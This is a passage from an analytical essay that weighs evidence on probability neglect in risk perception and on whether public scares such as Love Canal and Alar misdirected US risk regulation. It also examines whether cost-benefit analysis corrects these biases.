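|---|---|---|---|
| Rottenstreich and Hsee | Loss of $20 | 99 times | 18 times (median) |
| Rottenstreich and Hsee | Electric shock | 99 times | 1.4 times (median) |
| Sunstein, Chicago | Cancer, plain description | 10 times | 2.7 times (mean) |
| Sunstein, Chicago | Cancer, gruesome description | 10 times | 1.8 times (mean) |
| Zeckhauser and Sunstein, Harvard | Cancer, plain description | 10 times | 4.1 times (mean) |
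| Zeckhauser and Sunstein, Harvard | Cancer, gruesome description | 10 times | 1.2 times (mean) |
| Zeckhauser and Sunstein, Harvard | Shock after class | 100 times | None (median) |
| Zeckhauser and Sunstein, Harvard | Shock in a year | 100 times | 2 times (median) |

The published version, *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011), overstates the result in its abstract, which describes the price of the shock as not varying between a 1% and a 100% chance. The median doubled for the shock a year away, and the mean was about twice as high for a certain shock in both versions of the experiment, though a few very large demands distorted the means. With as few as 12 people in a group, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. Still, a doubling is small compared with a hundredfold increase in probability, so the basic result holds.

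Other studies have varied the type of danger. Peter Sandman and colleagues (1998) compared radiation from nuclear waste, which tends to make people angry, with radon, which usually doesn't. People reacted the same way to a 1 in 100,000 risk from nuclear waste as to a 1 in 1,000,000 risk. Calling the source nuclear waste affected how threatened they felt almost as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk did. But people may have good reasons to object more strongly to a danger that someone else imposed on them, so the size of this effect doesn't show how much they erred. Eric Johnson and colleagues (1993) found that people would pay more for flight insurance covering terrorism than for insurance covering every cause, which is harder to defend because the second policy includes the first.

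### The replication that tested a kiss

In another experiment in the 2001 paper, Rottenstreich and Hsee asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss. When there was only a 1% chance of getting either prize, 70% chose it. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that probability matters less for an emotionally rich prize, so the kiss kept more of its appeal than the money as the odds got worse.

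In Many Labs 2, Richard Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated well-known psychology experiments with large international samples, and they gave 7,218 people the same choice. This time 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely. The effect was in the opposite direction to the original and very small, at 0.08 standard deviations compared with 0.74. It was statistically significant, but a sample this large can make even a trivial difference significant.

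Many Labs 2 did not repeat the shock experiment. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists it as the only attempt to replicate any part of *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, and records it as a failure. The $7 and $10 figures have therefore not been tested by a direct replication. The Harvard experiment is the closest to a second test, but its students named a price for accepting a shock, not for avoiding one.

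The failure should still lower confidence in the general idea that emotion makes people less sensitive to probability, because the kiss experiment tested that idea directly. It is weaker evidence against a narrower claim about fear and pain. The cognitive argument depends on this narrower claim, which has some independent support from choices about medicines.

### Ignored, or only given less weight?

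In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed that strong emotion exaggerates this distortion. Their hypothesis was milder than the word "neglect" implies, since that word suggests people ignore probability altogether.

Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (2014), tried to distinguish the two possibilities. They first asked students in Basel how much they would pay to avoid various drug side effects. Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid a fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. The student then chose between drug A, with a 15% chance of fever, and drug B, with a 10% chance of insomnia. In a separate task, the student faced the same choice with money, between a 15% chance of losing 20 francs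 and a 10% chance of losing 25.

Someone who multiplies each loss by its probability will choose B both times, because B's expected loss is 2.50 francs and A's is 3. Someone who considers only the worst outcome will choose A, because a fever is less bad than insomnia. In the first study, with 40 students, people reversed their choices between the two tasks 46% of the time. The worst-outcome rule best described 5% of them when they were choosing between sums of money and 45% when they were choosing between side effects. In a later study of 96 students, these shares were 21% and 76%.

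In the later study, the students had to click on boxes to reveal the outcomes and probabilities, so Pachur and colleagues could see what information they looked at. With money, the students looked at outcomes and probabilities equally often, about 5.5 times each per choice. With side effects, they looked at outcomes 4.5 times and at probabilities 4 times. They still paid attention to probability, even if many chose as though they hadn't. A separate study with hotel luxuries instead of side effects found a smaller shift away from probability, so the effect may be stronger for bad outcomes than for good ones.

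They also fitted a version of prospect theory in which a person turns each stated probability *p* into a decision weight:

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

Here δ raises or lowers all the weights, and γ measures how much differences in probability matter. If both equal 1, a person uses the stated probabilities. If δ is 1 and γ is 0.6, a 1% chance counts as about 6% and a 99% chance as about 94%. If γ is close to zero, both chances count as about 50%.

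The best estimates of γ in the two side-effect studies were 0.34 and 0.60 for money, and 0.001 in both studies for side effects. The weighting model explained the choices about side effects about as well as the worst-outcome rule did, but only with almost flat weights, which in practice differ little from ignoring probabilities. However, the estimates pool everyone's choices, so they could reflect a mixture of people who used the probabilities and people who didn't. In the first study, neither model predicted the choices about side effects much better than chance.

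One objection is that the difference came from arithmetic rather than emotion, because the students found it harder to multiply a fever by 15% than to multiply 20 francs by 15%. Pachur and colleagues reply that upsetting side effects reduced sensitivity to probability more than mild ones did, although neither kind was presented as a number. Sensitivity was also lower in a related experiment that showed people the money value beside each side effect.

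Probability may affect people's feelings less than it affects their choices. In one experiment, people waiting for an electric shock had similar heart rates whether the chance of receiving it was 50% or 100%. In another, the prices people would pay for risky investments changed with the chance of a loss, but their reported worry barely changed. A person can therefore worry as much about a remote danger as about a likely one, but still act differently.

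Studies with real shocks also suggest that people give probability less weight rather than neglecting it completely. In *A shocking experiment*, 37 people in Atlanta went through 180 trials, each with a possibility of a painful shock. They responded to the probabilities, but overweighted small chances and underweighted large ones, as people do when gambling with money. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (2025) suggests that this pattern may not need an emotional explanation. It derives the pattern from the way the mind encodes probabilities, with more precision near 0 and 1 than in the middle, and finds support in how people price lotteries and choose between them. The theory has not been tested on frightening outcomes, so it can't rule out an additional effect of fear.

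People misweigh the probability of ordinary risks. Some come close to ignoring probability when a risk is frightening, though the evidence for this comes mostly from students making hypothetical choices. If people overweight small probabilities, drawing less attention to them might help, but if people overlook probabilities, making them more prominent would help.

### Behaviour when people have to pay

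Markets are a harder test of these findings because people who ignore probability there lose money or safety. Sunstein accepts that markets probably reduce the problem. Cars with a lower probability of serious injury sell for more, and wage studies suggest, without proving it, that employers pay more for jobs with slightly higher risks of death. This evidence somewhat supports the official value of a statistical life, which is based mainly on wages. But a market can price risk sensibly even if most people don't think about probability, as long as enough attentive buyers and workers move prices in the right direction. Sunstein found no clear data on whether wages distinguish a risk of 4 in 100,000 from one of 7 in 100,000.

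Insurance provides better evidence of availability bias than the surveys about causes of death do, because it involves real purchases. People who live on flood plains are much less likely to buy flood insurance if there hasn't been a flood recently, and the same pattern appears with earthquake insurance. Part of the rise in purchases after a disaster may be sensible, since people have learned something about where they live. The later decline is harder to explain this way, because they are unlikely to have learned that the danger has gone.

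People also seem to pay more attention to probability when the cost of a precaution is obvious to them. Sunstein cites an unpublished study by Matthew Harrington, who found that frequent flyers would give up less money and time than other people to reduce the small risk of an air disaster. The cost of a precaution is usually less obvious to voters. Zeckhauser and Sunstein point out that people who demand protection from an environmental risk often don't pay for it themselves. Probability neglect should therefore be worse in politics than in consumer choices, but none of these experiments measured what people demand from their governments.

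## Did public panic misdirect risk regulation in the United States?

The evidence that governments follow the public's mistakes is mostly historical. Kuran and Sunstein describe several scares, chiefly Love Canal and Alar, a chemical once sprayed on apples. Breyer and Sunstein also use a comparison of expert and public rankings of environmental problems, and a table of what different rules cost per life saved. Critics have challenged all of this evidence, and some of it looks weaker now than it did when it was published.

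### Love Canal

Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company filled an abandoned canal in Niagara Falls with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. It covered the waste with soil and sold the site to the local school board for $1. A school and more than 200 houses went up around it. After several years of heavy rain, the canal overflowed in 1976, and local newspapers began to report that residents feared for their health.

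Kuran and Sunstein describe what followed as an availability cascade. In early 1978, EPA confirmed low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements but did not consider them threatening. That summer Lois Gibbs, a resident who had read the newspaper stories, began taking a petition door to door. In August the state health commissioner declared an emergency and sought to move pregnant women and children under two, and the other residents asked why their health mattered less. Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families.

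The alarm continued even as scientists began to doubt the danger. Studies reporting high rates of miscarriage and damaged chromosomes got wide coverage, and reviewers discredited them only later. In 1980 a panel appointed by Carey endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but it had little influence. In May residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion to clean up abandoned waste sites. By 1994 the total had reached $13.6 billion. Kuran and Sunstein argue that campaigns on diet and exercise could have saved tens of thousands of lives a year for much less.

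Kuran and Sunstein wrote in 1999 that nobody had proved that the contamination, "assuming it occurred", ever posed a significant risk. There is now little doubt that it occurred. Investigators took more than 800 air samples from 400 homes and found the highest levels of two industrial chemicals nearest the landfill. Stored blood samples from people who had lived closest to the landfill also contained higher levels of two of its chemicals.

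Love Canal's effect on health is less clear. In 1996 New York's health department began tracing more than 6,000 former residents. Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2009), in *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents*, found 304 cancers among 5,052 of them, 0.95 times the number expected from rates in the state outside New York City. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 1.05, so a large overall increase is unlikely. Bladder and kidney cancers were more than 40% above the expected number, but with so few cases this could be chance.

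*Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2008) also found overall death rates close to normal. Deaths from heart attacks were 39% above the state rate but no higher than in the surrounding county. Deaths from injuries, including suicides and car accidents, were 41% above the state rate and also higher than in the county. The researchers could not rule out an effect of the chemicals or of psychological stress, and if stress was the cause, the crisis itself may have led to some of the deaths.

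The strongest evidence of harm concerns births. *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York* (Austin et al., 2011) found a statistically significant excess of premature births among children born at Love Canal before the relocation. Boys born between 1983 and 1996 also had more birth defects than expected, though this could be due to chance.

These results make it unlikely that Love Canal was the disaster many residents feared, but they don't show that it was safe. Half the people in the cancer study were under 30 when the follow-up began, the researchers had to leave out cancers diagnosed before 1979, and nobody had measured most residents' exposure. The Sun Journal (2004) reported the health department's warning that finding no effect might only mean it had failed to identify one. Because of the evacuation, the studies also measured harm to people who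 had moved away, and who might have been less healthy if they had stayed.

Both sides have claimed more than the evidence supports. Reason's *Love Canal, Three Decades Later* reports that former residents were not especially prone to birth defects, which is hard to reconcile with the figures for boys. In *The Final White Wash at Love Canal*, campaigners at the Center for Health, Environment and Justice call the increases in bladder and kidney cancer serious adverse effects, although neither was statistically significant. Clapp (2009) argues more defensibly in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished* that only further follow-up can settle the question.

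### Alar

Growers used the chemical Alar to keep apples on the tree longer and make them look better. Alar breaks down partly into UDMH, which causes tumours in laboratory animals. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, used preliminary results from a study by Alar's manufacturer, Uniroyal, to estimate that about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer. The television programme *60 Minutes* presented the claim in front of an apple marked with a skull and crossbones. Many schools stopped serving apples, and one caller asked officials whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump.

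According to Kuran and Sunstein, the EPA estimated the risk from Alar at only 1 in 111,000 and later lowered the estimate to 1 in 250,000, but it announced the first figure after demand for apples had collapsed. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months, and Uniroyal stopped selling Alar in the United States. A United Nations panel later concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people.

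EPA wanted to ban Alar before the public had heard of it. The agency announced a plan to do so in 1986 and then backed off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Apples and Alar*. In May 1989 it decided to go ahead because lifetime exposure might pose an unreasonable risk, though it found no short-term danger that would justify an emergency suspension, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Agency Admits Underestimating Exposure to Cancer-Causing Chemical*. EPA's *Daminozide (Alar) Pesticide Canceled for Food Uses* cites tumours in mice as part of the reason. The agency concluded in its final report in 1992, quoted in NRDC's *All About Alar*, that the risk to the public in 1989 had been "unreasonable".

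The scientific dispute continued for decades. The American Council on Science and Health (2009), which regards the scare as baseless, objects that mice in some early tests received several times the maximum tolerated dose. HuffPost's *The True Alar Story III* defends the NRDC and criticises EPA for treating the whole population as adults in its calculations. The two sides also disagree about what EPA estimated. HuffPost gives the figure as 45 cancers per million people, five times what Kuran and Sunstein report. Goldman, a scientist who reviewed the NRDC's report and later ran EPA's toxics programme, told ABC7 New York's *Chemicals coat apples decades after Alar scare* that she had agreed Alar was probably breaking down into a carcinogen but worried that the group was being more alarmist than necessary.

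Kuran and Sunstein suggest that withdrawing Alar might have failed any form of cost-benefit analysis, partly because more expensive apples would lead people to eat less fruit. Their own figures don't clearly show this. The NRDC's estimates imply that at least 20 million preschool children were exposed, so a risk of 1 in 250,000 would mean about 80 cancers. If all were fatal, preventing them would be worth $800 million at $10 million per death, far more than the Washington growers lost. Discounting would shrink that figure, because most of the cancers would appear decades later. If the UN panel was right, there were no cancers to prevent. Whether the withdrawal was worthwhile therefore depends mainly on the toxicology, which cost-benefit analysis could not have settled.

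### Did the money follow the public's ranking?

For EPA's 1987 report *Unfinished Business*, agency staff ranked environmental problems by the harm each still caused under existing controls. The American public ranked the problems very differently, putting hazardous waste sites first, above pesticides, indoor air pollution and the thinning of the ozone layer. EPA's experts gave waste sites a lower priority and were more concerned about indoor air and climate change. Breyer and Sunstein also cite EPA's admission that its resources did not go to the problems it considered most important.

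Driesen (2001), in *Getting Our Priorities Straight*, argues that those who say public panic misdirected regulation have misread the spending. The federal government spent a lot on Superfund because it paid for the clean-ups itself, often because it was hard to identify the companies responsible for old dumps. Under the Clean Air Act it mostly wrote rules, and companies paid to comply. When private spending is included, the country spent far more on clean air, which EPA's experts ranked highly, than on waste sites. The federal budget alone can't show that the public's fears determined where the money went.

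Driesen also accuses Breyer and Sunstein of confusing priorities with strictness. A government could tackle the worst problems first and still regulate each of them too strictly. If the government had chosen its targets badly, EPA's lists of pollutants should contain glaring mistakes. The agency's main list for air pollution included lead, ozone, carbon monoxide and fine particles, and Driesen notes that the reformers never say which of these should have been left unregulated. He also points out that Breyer described his own examples of bad regulation as selective and extreme.

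This is a good answer to the claim that the whole system had its priorities wrong. It is a weaker defence of Superfund, because Congress could have chosen the right pollutants for the Clean Air Act and still overspent on waste dumps.

### The price of a life saved

In 1986 John Morrall, an economist at the White House budget office, published a table of 44 regulations and the cost of each per life saved. A copy titled *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations Per Life Saved* includes these entries, in 1984 dollars.

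| Rule | Status | Lives saved per year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer steering columns in cars | Final | 1,300 | $100,000 |
| Fire protection in aircraft cabins | Final | 15 | $200,000 |
| Workplace asbestos (1972) | Final | 396 | $7.4 million |
| DES, a hormone, in cattle feed | Final | 68 | $132 million |
| Benzene from maleic anhydride plants | Rejected | 0.029 | $820 million |
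| Workplace formaldehyde | Proposed | 0.01 | $72 billion |

In later versions of the table, the highest figure is $5.7 trillion. Such figures come from dividing a rule's cost by the tiny number of deaths it is expected to prevent. The formaldehyde proposal would have cost about $720 million a year and prevented one death a century. The table omits the benefits of preventing nonfatal illness and protecting wildlife, and Driesen faults Breyer for relying on such a crude measure.

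If the figures are right, the government could save many more lives by spending less on regulating chemicals and more on car safety. But of the 11 most expensive entries, eight had been rejected and three were only proposals when Morrall compiled the table, though the government did later adopt a formaldehyde standard. The rejections suggest that officials were already stopping some of the worst ideas.

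Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, made this and other objections in *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998). She found that Morrall had often replaced the agencies' estimates of benefits with less favourable ones of his own. Donohue's *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting* (1999) accepts much of this criticism. Morrall had concluded that about half of the 44 rules cost too much. Heinzerling reduced the number from 22 to 11 by correcting the estimates and removing rules that had never taken effect, and then to two by refusing to discount future deaths.

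Morrall discounted future deaths at 10% a year, which makes a large difference for cancer rules. Suppose a rule costs $2 million for each cancer death it prevents 30 years from now. At 10%, each of those deaths counts as about one-seventeenth of a death today, so the cost per life rises to about $35 million. At 3% it is about $5 million. Heinzerling would leave it at $2 million because a person who dies in 30 years still loses a whole life. Donohue thinks that 10% is probably too high, but that a rate of zero exaggerates the benefits as badly as Morrall exaggerated the costs. He adds that the system would hardly deserve praise if a quarter of its rules were defective.

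Defenders of the table can also cite a later comparison of five health rules with five safety rules by the Office of Management and Budget. It relied mainly on data from the agencies and again found that the safety rules tended to save lives more cheaply. This answers the complaint about Morrall's substitutions, at least for these ten rules, but the estimates for individual rules varied widely. The broad difference between safety and health rules therefore looks real, but the enormous figures at the bottom of the table are poor evidence of what government did.

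### Sixty thousand lives a year

The most quoted estimate of the harm done by bad priorities comes from Tammy Tengs and John Graham. They collected data on 185 ways of saving lives, including medical treatment, accident prevention and the control of toxic substances, and calculated that the country could save an additional 60,200 lives a year for the same money, or save the same number of lives for $31.1 billion less. Graham, who became head of OIRA in 2001, called the existing pattern "statistical murder".

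Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, objects that much of this money was never spent. Ninety of the 185 measures were environmental, and EPA had implemented only 11 of those. Tengs told the Senate that the study treated only 20 of the 185 as wholly unimplemented, so it must have assumed that companies were at least partly following 59 or more environmental rules that didn't exist. Some measures also appeared more than once, including one for radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants that appeared five times.

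Tengs replied that, according to the experts she and Graham had consulted, companies might have adopted some of these controls without being required to. Heinzerling finds this implausible, since few companies would volunteer to spend millions of dollars on benefits that mostly go to other people. Heinzerling could not work out how much the mistake inflated the total, because Tengs and Graham didn't publish their assumptions for each measure.

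The source of the extra lives saved matters more for the panic theory. Over half came from medicine, and only about 5% from controlling toxic substances. Moving resources within EPA accounted for less than 2%, or at most about 1,200 lives a year. Tengs herself protested that the research was not about the regulatory system and that saying otherwise misrepresented it. Heinzerling shows that Graham had presented it to Congress as evidence for regulatory reform. Even if the total is correct, it mostly shows that the United States was neglecting cheap ways to prevent accidents and treat disease. That fits the idea that people overlook dull dangers, but it doesn't show that fear of chemicals was causing 60,000 deaths a year.

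### Scares that led to useful laws

Kuran and Sunstein don't regard every cascade as harmful, and a scare that exaggerates one danger can still lead to a worthwhile law. Clapp credits Love Canal and similar cases with bringing about Superfund, which paid to clean up the most dangerous sites. Amendments in 1986 created a federal agency to study the health of people living near contaminated land, which helped fund the later research on Love Canal's residents. The scare therefore contributed to what is now known about the size of the danger.

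The NRDC makes a similar case for Alar. In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences reported that children are more vulnerable than adults to pesticides in food. Three years later Congress unanimously passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which set stricter standards for children and required the EPA to reassess every existing limit on pesticide residues. The NRDC helped write the act and has an interest in taking credit for it, and it passed seven years after the scare. But the NRDC's original complaint, that regulators paid too little attention to children, turned out to be right.

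These laws apply to thousands of sites and chemicals, so whether Love Canal was dangerous doesn't determine whether Superfund was worthwhile. Kuran and Sunstein think it was wasteful, and cite Kip Viscusi, who calls the risk from waste sites almost negligible compared with more basic dangers. They also argue that there are cheaper ways to replace a suspect chemical than frightening the whole country. But in Alar's case, the calmer process had been under way for at least three years, and EPA had proposed a ban and then dropped it. Without the scare, there would probably have been more delay.

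### Panic, statutes, lobbying and courts

Neither the rankings nor the tables show that panic caused the pattern. To show that, researchers would need to compare dangers of similar size that received different amounts of publicity, and check that regulation became stricter after the publicity began.

The case studies provide some evidence on whether public alarm came before plans to regulate. Alarm clearly came first in the case of TWA Flight 800, which crashed in 1996 and killed 230 people. Kuran and Sunstein report signs that officials privately doubted that terrorists were responsible. Even so, a White House commission proposed new security measures within 45 days of its creation, and most became law within another month, at a direct cost to taxpayers of about $400 million a year. At Love Canal, publicity was crucial to getting Superfund passed, but EPA had been drafting a law on waste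 sites before the story became national news. The Alar scare also hastened a decision that officials had already considered.

Public panic does not easily explain the costs per life saved in Morrall's table. Plane crashes are among the most vivid dangers, yet the three aviation rules in the table cost less than $1 million for each life saved. Some of the most expensive rules concern emissions from types of factory that most voters had never heard of.

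The wording of statutes explains some of the pattern better than public panic does. In the table, all seven safety rules from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration cost less than $3 million per life saved, while all ten of its health rules cost more than $7 million. Congress had told the agency to limit toxic substances as far as feasible, and in 1981 the Supreme Court held that this instruction ruled out a cost-benefit test. Discounting widens the gap further, because cancer kills years after exposure while accidents kill immediately.

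Lawsuits and lobbying also shaped risk regulation. EPA regulated very few toxic water pollutants until environmental groups sued and won a settlement covering 65 more. Driesen suggests that this list may have reflected bargaining between government, industry and campaigners as much as the agency's judgment. Congress also used budget bills to forbid spending on climate change, a problem EPA ranked near the top. This ban did not require public panic, and it widened the gap between expert priorities and government action.

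These causes can also work together. A scare may lead Congress to pass a strict law, which campaigners then enforce in court for decades after the public has lost interest. If that is how panic affects regulation, a better estimate of the risk will often come too late to change the rule, because the agency still has to obey the statute.

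## Does carrying out a cost-benefit analysis remove the biases?

The cognitive argument depends on officials judging dangers better when they carry out a cost-benefit analysis than when they don't. Researchers have tested this premise less than the others. The obvious experiment is to have officials decide what to do about a frightening but unlikely danger, with half of them doing an analysis first, and compare the decisions, but nobody seems to have run it. The existing evidence covers parts of the question: whether officials are biased, what makes people notice small probabilities, and what happens to rules after agencies analyse them.

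### Officials make mistakes too

Sunstein accepted that agencies can neglect probability just as individuals do, and he saw the courts as part of the remedy. In 1980 the Supreme Court told workplace regulators to show that a risk was "significant" before controlling it. In 1991 an appeals court struck down EPA's ban on most asbestos products because the costs were out of proportion to the benefits. Sunstein thought this area of law was still in its early stages.

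Viscusi and Gayer argue in *Behavioral Public Choice* that officials have the usual human biases as well as political incentives that can lead to worse policies, and that the public's mistakes put pressure on them to act. The Mercatus Center's *Behavioral Economics and Biased Regulators* concludes that nobody can be confident that policies set by biased regulators will improve welfare. That conclusion assumes that no procedure corrects the bias, but Sunstein claims that cost-benefit analysis does.

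The best experimental evidence on officials comes from *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri 2019), which surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. Some saw a table showing how many patients' rashes got better or worse with and without a new skin cream. Others saw the same numbers in a table about whether the incomes of the poorest 40% had risen or fallen in places that did and didn't raise the minimum wage. The numbers were chosen so that anyone who compared only two of the four would get the wrong answer.

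Of the staff, 65% read the table correctly when it was about the skin cream, but only 45% did when it was about the minimum wage, which is worse than guessing. Their politics explained some of the errors. Staff who most strongly favoured equal incomes were 6.3 percentage points less likely than neutral colleagues to read the table correctly when it showed that a higher minimum wage had hurt the poor. Those at the opposite extreme were 7.2 points less likely to read it correctly when it showed that the poor had gained. These effects are much smaller than the 20-point gap between the two topics, so politics probably isn't the whole explanation. Staff with economics degrees were more accurate overall, but their accuracy did not drop significantly less than their colleagues' when the topic was the minimum wage.

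The same staff also chose between two treatments for a disease expected to infect 12,000 people. One would certainly save 4,000, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Only 22% chose the gamble when the question described the outcomes as lives saved, but 65% did when it described them as deaths. Students had given similar answers in Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment.

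Banuri and colleagues tested confirmation bias and framing, not availability bias or probability neglect, and their subjects weren't risk regulators. They also answered an online survey without doing an analysis. The results show that expertise and a duty to be impartial don't prevent biased judgement, but a careful procedure might still correct it. Banuri and colleagues say it is unclear whether safeguards such as cost-benefit analysis work.

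Banuri and colleagues tested one safeguard, discussion. At a retreat for the British department's economists, 81 people answered the questions alone in the morning, and most of them answered again in pairs in the afternoon. Accuracy on the tables rose by 12%, though practice may have helped, and the effect of describing outcomes as lives saved or lives lost didn't shrink. According to a World Bank brief on the study, discussion eliminated sunk-cost bias, the tendency to continue with a project because of money already spent. Banuri and colleagues suspect that discussion works when there is a right answer that people recognise once somebody says it. If they are right, colleagues who check a cost-benefit analysis should be good at catching a mistake in the expected number of deaths, but much less good at agreeing how much to spend on preventing those deaths.

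### What makes people notice the odds

People can become more sensitive to small probabilities with help. A 2001 study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found that people would pay the same to insure against three very different risks. The researchers also asked people to judge the safety of chemical plants. People could tell low probabilities apart only when they were given fairly rich comparisons as well as the numbers, such as descriptions of car accident risks that fell at different points on the same scale.

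Pictures can also help. In a national survey in 2001, Phaedra Corso, James Hammitt and John Graham asked Americans what they would pay to reduce their chance of dying in a car crash. Without a visual aid, the amounts people gave did not vary reliably with the size of the reduction. When people saw the risk as marked dots in a large array, the amounts rose almost in proportion to the reduction.

A risk ladder is another aid. It lists levels of exposure from low to high and gives an estimate of the harm at each level, often with a comparison to a familiar risk such as smoking. Readers can then see where their own exposure falls. But Peter Sandman and colleagues found in 1994 that readers felt more threatened by the same risk when it appeared on a higher rung of the ladder.

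A typical cost-benefit analysis isn't much like any of these aids. It covers one rule and reports totals, such as ten deaths prevented at a value of $100 million. These totals don't show the probability of harm to each person, so a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 to ten million people and a risk of 1 in 1,000 to ten thousand people both appear as ten deaths. The closest thing to a ladder is a ranking of many rules by cost per life saved, and agencies don't normally produce one when they propose a rule.

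The analysis therefore does the multiplication for officials, so they can get the right answer without feeling the difference between two small probabilities. This is an advantage over visual aids, which have to work on every reader. But officials may not act on the answer, like the travellers who accept that the risk of a crash is tiny and still won't fly. Sunstein's best reply is that the analysis also shows what the precaution would cost, which should draw attention back to the odds, though his main evidence for this is the study of frequent flyers, not officials.

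### Money values from frightened people

If analysts survey people about what they would pay to avoid a risk, the answers may reflect the same insensitivity to probability that the analysis is supposed to correct.

Sunstein's arsenic survey shows how large the problem could be. If an agency used his students' average payments, $71.25 for the smaller risk and $194.44 for the larger, to value two rules that each protect ten million people, it would value the rules at $712.5 million and about $1.94 billion.

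| Risk removed | Deaths prevented | Benefit at survey values | Benefit at $10 million per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | $713 million | $100 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | $1,944 million | $1,000 million |

If the first rule cost $300 million, it would pass easily at the survey values and fail badly at $10 million per death. At the survey values, it is also worth more than a third as much as the second rule, although it prevents only a tenth as many deaths. An analysis using those values would reproduce the students' probability neglect in an official document and make it look objective.

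US agencies mostly avoid this by using a single value of a statistical life for every rule. The benefit then rises in exact proportion to the number of deaths prevented, even if the people who supplied the value didn't think proportionally. EPA's figure also rests mainly on wage studies, not surveys. But if people respond too weakly to probability, studies of smaller risks will produce higher values, so the official figure still depends partly on which risks researchers studied. Surveys matter more for benefits that nobody buys or sells, such as the survival of a rare species.

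Sunstein answers that government should respond to people's considered values rather than to figures derived from their fear. He grants that ordinary people sometimes have rational concerns that experts disregard. He objects only when people think about how bad an outcome is and ignore how likely it is. An agency could therefore spend more on preventing cancer deaths than on preventing other deaths if people still wanted this once they understood the probabilities.

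This is a good answer in principle, but somebody has to decide which values count as considered. If officials decide, the method relies on their judgement where it was supposed to measure the public's. A more modest solution is for researchers to test the surveys by asking about risks of different sizes, using aids such as Corso's dots, and rejecting results that don't rise with the risk. This removes one recognisable mistake while still letting the results reflect people's greater dread of some deaths.

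### What the numbers crowd out

Quantifying a policy's effects can also introduce a new bias. Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, ran 21 experiments in which more than 23,000 people chose between two options, each better than the other on one feature. The researchers varied which feature was shown as a number and which was shown in words or pictures. People tended to prefer the option that was better on the feature shown as a number, a tendency the researchers call quantification fixation.

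One experiment asked people which of two software engineers to promote. The first was more likely to advance through the company, and the second was more likely to stay. When both chances were given as numbers, 28% chose the first engineer, and when both were given in words, 33% did, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But 44% chose the first engineer when only the chance of advancement was a number, compared with 22% when only the chance of staying was. People had a key showing the percentage each phrase stood for, so they didn't have to guess what the words meant.

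In another experiment, closer to public policy, people chose between two proposals for a park, one with greater benefits to the community and one that was more efficient. When benefits were shown as a number and efficiency as a bar graph, 84% chose the more beneficial park, compared with 75% when efficiency was shown as the number. This difference disappeared when the scores were awkward, such as 51 out of 68 instead of 75 out of 100, which suggests that people rely on numbers because they are easy to compare.

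The effect also appeared when real money was at stake. In a nationally representative sample, it was stronger among people who felt comfortable with numbers, while mathematical skill made no clear difference. This is a concern for cost-benefit analysis because the economists who practise it are probably comfortable with numbers, although Chang and colleagues didn't study officials.

In the engineer experiment, people chose much the same way when everything was quantified as when nothing was, which suggests that the problem is partial quantification. This is also normal in regulation. Hahn and Tetlock (2008), in *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?*, report that 69% of a sample of 74 US analyses of environmental rules gave no quantitative information on net benefits. Two EPA analyses from the early 1990s gave costs in dollars and estimated how many lives a rule would save,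 but didn't put a dollar value on those lives. EPA's 2026 decision to stop putting a dollar value on better health creates the same imbalance. Clinton's order tells agencies to consider effects they can't quantify, but Chang's results suggest that even people who are trying to be fair will give those effects less weight.

Analysts can also affect the result by deciding what to include in the total. Gayer (2015), in *Energy efficiency, risk and uncertainty, and behavioral public choice*, discusses his work with Viscusi on US energy-efficiency standards. Suppose a family buys a cheap, inefficient refrigerator. If the agency assumes the family made a mistake, it can count the savings from a more efficient model as a benefit of banning the cheap one. If the family needed the cash for something else, much of that benefit does not exist. Whether the rule passes could depend on that assumption,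 yet a casual reader of the totals would not notice it. Banuri and colleagues remark that policy professionals are often good at hiding questionable assumptions in footnotes and appendices.

### Optimistic forecasts

Even an honest analyst may be too optimistic. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) compared forecasts with results for a large sample of public investments, such as roads and railways. They conclude that a typical forecast overstates the ratio of benefits to costs by 50% to 200%, depending on the type of project. They also criticize Sunstein, who they think trusts experts too much.

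The average project in their data cost 1.43 times the forecast and delivered 0.83 times the expected benefits in its first year. Suppose a bridge is forecast to cost $100 million and bring benefits of $10 million a year for 25 years. Discounted at 4%, those benefits are worth $156 million, so the bridge looks like a good investment. With average errors, it would cost $143 million and its benefits would be worth $130 million, so it should not be built.

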